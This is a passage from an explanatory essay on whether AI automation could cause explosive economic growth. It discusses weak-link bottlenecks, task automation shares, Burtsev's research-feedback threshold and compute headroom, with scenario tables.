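The 13 per cent figure depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Davidson and colleagues set this elasticity at exactly 1, which puts no upper limit on output, but many economists think the true value is lower.

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones examined Good's claim in a 2019 paper. In their simplest equation, a machine's rate of improvement depends on its present ability, and one number determines whether growth fades or explodes. They also analysed an economy in which machines can do some tasks and others still need people. According to Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), the 2019 paper concluded that bottlenecks may hold growth back, but that explosive growth is possible if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas.

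Jones and Tonetti call the tasks that hold back production "weak links". With an elasticity below 1, every task is essential. Even if all the other tasks had infinite output, the one remaining task would still limit total output. As machines improve at a task, its output becomes plentiful and further improvement adds less and less to the total.

This would undo the low threshold quite quickly. Take the simplified calculation again, with AI doing 13 per cent of tasks, but suppose the elasticity is 0.5. At first, 1 per cent more AI labour adds 0.13 per cent to the total work done in each sector. By the time AI labour has grown tenfold, another 1 per cent adds only about 0.015 per cent, and the combined factor has fallen from 1 to about 0.1. To keep it at 1, AI would have to take over more tasks as it went along:

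| AI labour on each automated task | Share of tasks that AI must do |
|---|---|
| 1 | 13% |
| 10 | 60% |
| 100 | 94% |
| 1,000 | 99.3% |

These shares would be lower if displaced workers moved into the remaining tasks (about 45 per cent instead of 60 in the second row), but the pattern would be the same. Davidson and colleagues agree that bottlenecks matter, but reply that growth can still be explosive if AI automates new tasks fast enough to offset them. That is correct, but their claim then depends on how soon AI can do nearly all tasks rather than on its doing 13 per cent of them.

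The argument covers both mental and manual work. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives a mental example, in which computers invert matrices at great speed but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Good's machine would by definition be better than people at those decisions too, so its weak links would be physical, such as installing equipment in a chip factory or waiting for cells to grow. The constraint would lift only if robots took over most of this work or people found ways of making chips that needed much less of it.

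History suggests that automating new tasks matters more than improving machines at tasks they already do. Jones and Tonetti estimate that the productivity of American businesses would have grown 87 per cent less between 1950 and 2023 if they had automated no new tasks after 1950 but their existing machines had kept improving. To date the automation of each task, Jones and Tonetti relied on ChatGPT's Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, and they describe this as a "heroic measurement".

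They then simulate the future with a model in which new ideas lead to more automation and automation leads to more ideas. If AI continues the broad historical pattern, economic growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If instead AI makes the whole economy automate as fast as the computer industry has, incomes become infinite, but only once machines take over the last weak links, around 2060.

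Jones and Tonetti's paper is a preliminary draft, and other people quote different figures from it. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cites an earlier version in which output is 4 per cent higher by 2040 and an explosion is perhaps detectable some time after 2100. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) reports that growth reaches 13 per cent a year by 2040 in the paper's fastest scenario. Bayesian Investor himself expects at least 30 per cent by then, because he thinks automation will happen sooner than Jones is willing to imagine. The disagreement is largely about when automation will happen, which an economic model can't determine. Jones and Tonetti infer the pace from past machines, each of which did a narrow job. A system that could learn new jobs by itself might take over tasks much faster, although for physical jobs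 somebody would still have to build the robots.

Weak links in the economy are also distinct from weak links in AI research. Suppose software accounts for 2 per cent of output and the elasticity is 0.5. Infinite software would then make the country only about 2 per cent richer, even if its AI systems were far more intelligent than humans. Jones also points out that weak links delay benefits more than harms. Breaking one link is enough to break a chain, so an AI system that was superhuman only at software engineering could help somebody attack the financial system.

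### Automating the whole economy

Some economists expect the great acceleration to come from automating work in general, not just AI research. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) finds that standard growth models consistently predict explosive growth once AI can replace people in most or all tasks. "Explosive" here means about ten times today's growth rate, a weaker condition than a growth rate that never stops rising.

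The economic argument for an industrial explosion is that machines could remove a limit on growth. A company that doubles its machines but not its staff usually gets less than twice the output. If machines also do the staff's work, that limit disappears, so growth can speed up without any new ideas.

Trammell and Korinek reach a similar conclusion in their review of the economic literature: fully automating production would dramatically raise growth even if machines did no research. Automating research and development would speed up the change but might not cause it alone. On this view, robots, factories and ordinary jobs are at least as important to watch as AI laboratories for predicting when growth would take off.

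One reply is that AI companies can automate software research first, without building robots. Korinek is also an author of the network model, in which a fully automated software sector needs only a small contribution from the rest of the economy. The two papers are consistent, because a loop with a return of 0.7 fades on its own but still provides most of the return needed for the combined loop to cross the threshold.

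Trammell proposes in his article for Epoch AI that there is a limit on how much researchers can usefully do at once, but he says automating research will probably still produce a technological explosion.

The case for including the whole economy is stronger for growth in income than for growth in machine intelligence. Most jobs contribute nothing directly to better AI, so automating hairdressing or hotel cleaning would affect AI progress mainly through the money and labour it freed. But chip production relies on mining, chemicals, construction and transport, so a long expansion of compute would draw on much of the industry that broad automation would transform.

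### When software gets ahead of construction

Crossing the threshold settles whether gains grow, but not how quickly. Burtsev's model includes the time that an improvement takes to come back as better research. His threshold is a ratio, R:

R = (boost to research from better AI × share of the boost that gets through) / rate at which progress gets harder

The "share that gets through" allows for ideas that fail their tests or never make it into a new system. If R is above 1, small gains grow from one development cycle to the next. The length of a cycle does not change R, but it limits the speed of growth. However much research people and machines do, the growth rate can't exceed the natural logarithm of R divided by the cycle time. With an R of 1.1, as in the two-sector example, a gain takes at least 3.6 years to double if a cycle lasts six months, and at least 29 years if a cycle lasts four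 years. A loop that needed a new chip factory every cycle could therefore be above the threshold and still look much like ordinary progress.

Burtsev's simulations use a scale from 0, for today's AI, to 1, the most that present research methods could achieve. He places human-level AI at 0.5 and far superhuman AI at 0.8. He assumes that without help from AI, researchers would reach human-level AI in 2050, roughly in line with surveys of experts, and far superhuman AI 72 years later.

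| Scenario | Years from 2026 to human-level AI | Further years to far superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| No help from AI | 24.0 | 72.0 |
| R always below 1 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| R slightly above 1 for a time | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| Strongest feedback | 4.5 | 0.45 |

In the third scenario, R starts at 0.75, peaks at about 1.06 and falls back below 1 well before AI reaches the human level, because the remaining problems get harder. The short period above 1 still brings the later stages forward by decades. In the second scenario, R never crosses the threshold, but the feedback still saves 22 years overall. Nobody has measured the strength of the feedback, and Burtsev chose values that produce different kinds of outcome.

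All four scenarios assume that construction keeps up with software. Burtsev then drops this assumption and defines *physical headroom* as the compute available when software first reaches the human level, divided by the compute a human-level system needs. He assumes that a far superhuman system needs 100 times as much compute as a human-level one, after allowing for better algorithms, and that available compute grows by about 28 per cent a year.

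The waiting times follow from those assumptions. With a headroom of 8, compute has to grow another 12.5-fold, which takes 10.1 years at 28 per cent a year. The last column uses the recent growth rate of 2.5-fold a year instead.

| Physical headroom | Years until compute is sufficient, at 28% a year | Years at 2.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10.1 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 15.6 | 4.3 |
| 0.75 | 19.6 | 5.3 |

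Burtsev applies the limit to the third scenario, where software needs 11.8 years to go from human level to far superhuman level. A headroom of 8 causes no delay, because the compute is ready before the software. With a headroom of 2, the wait for compute adds almost four years. With a headroom of 0.75, there is too little compute even for the first human-level system, which arrives about a year late. The far superhuman system arrives nearly eight years late.

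The same limit would matter far more in his fastest scenario, where software covers the distance in less than six months. Even with a headroom of 8, the compute would not be ready for ten years. Faster software would shorten that wait only if it also reduced the compute required or sped up construction.

Both main assumptions could be badly wrong. People have recently expanded compute much faster than 28 per cent a year, though they may not be able to keep up that pace for long. The hundredfold requirement is a guess, and a software breakthrough might make most of it unnecessary.

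Burtsev also models the shortage as a limit on which systems a developer can deploy, but not as something that directly weakens the research loop. His software curve keeps rising even when a system is too large for the available chips and so can't do any research. A real shortage would probably slow software progress as well.
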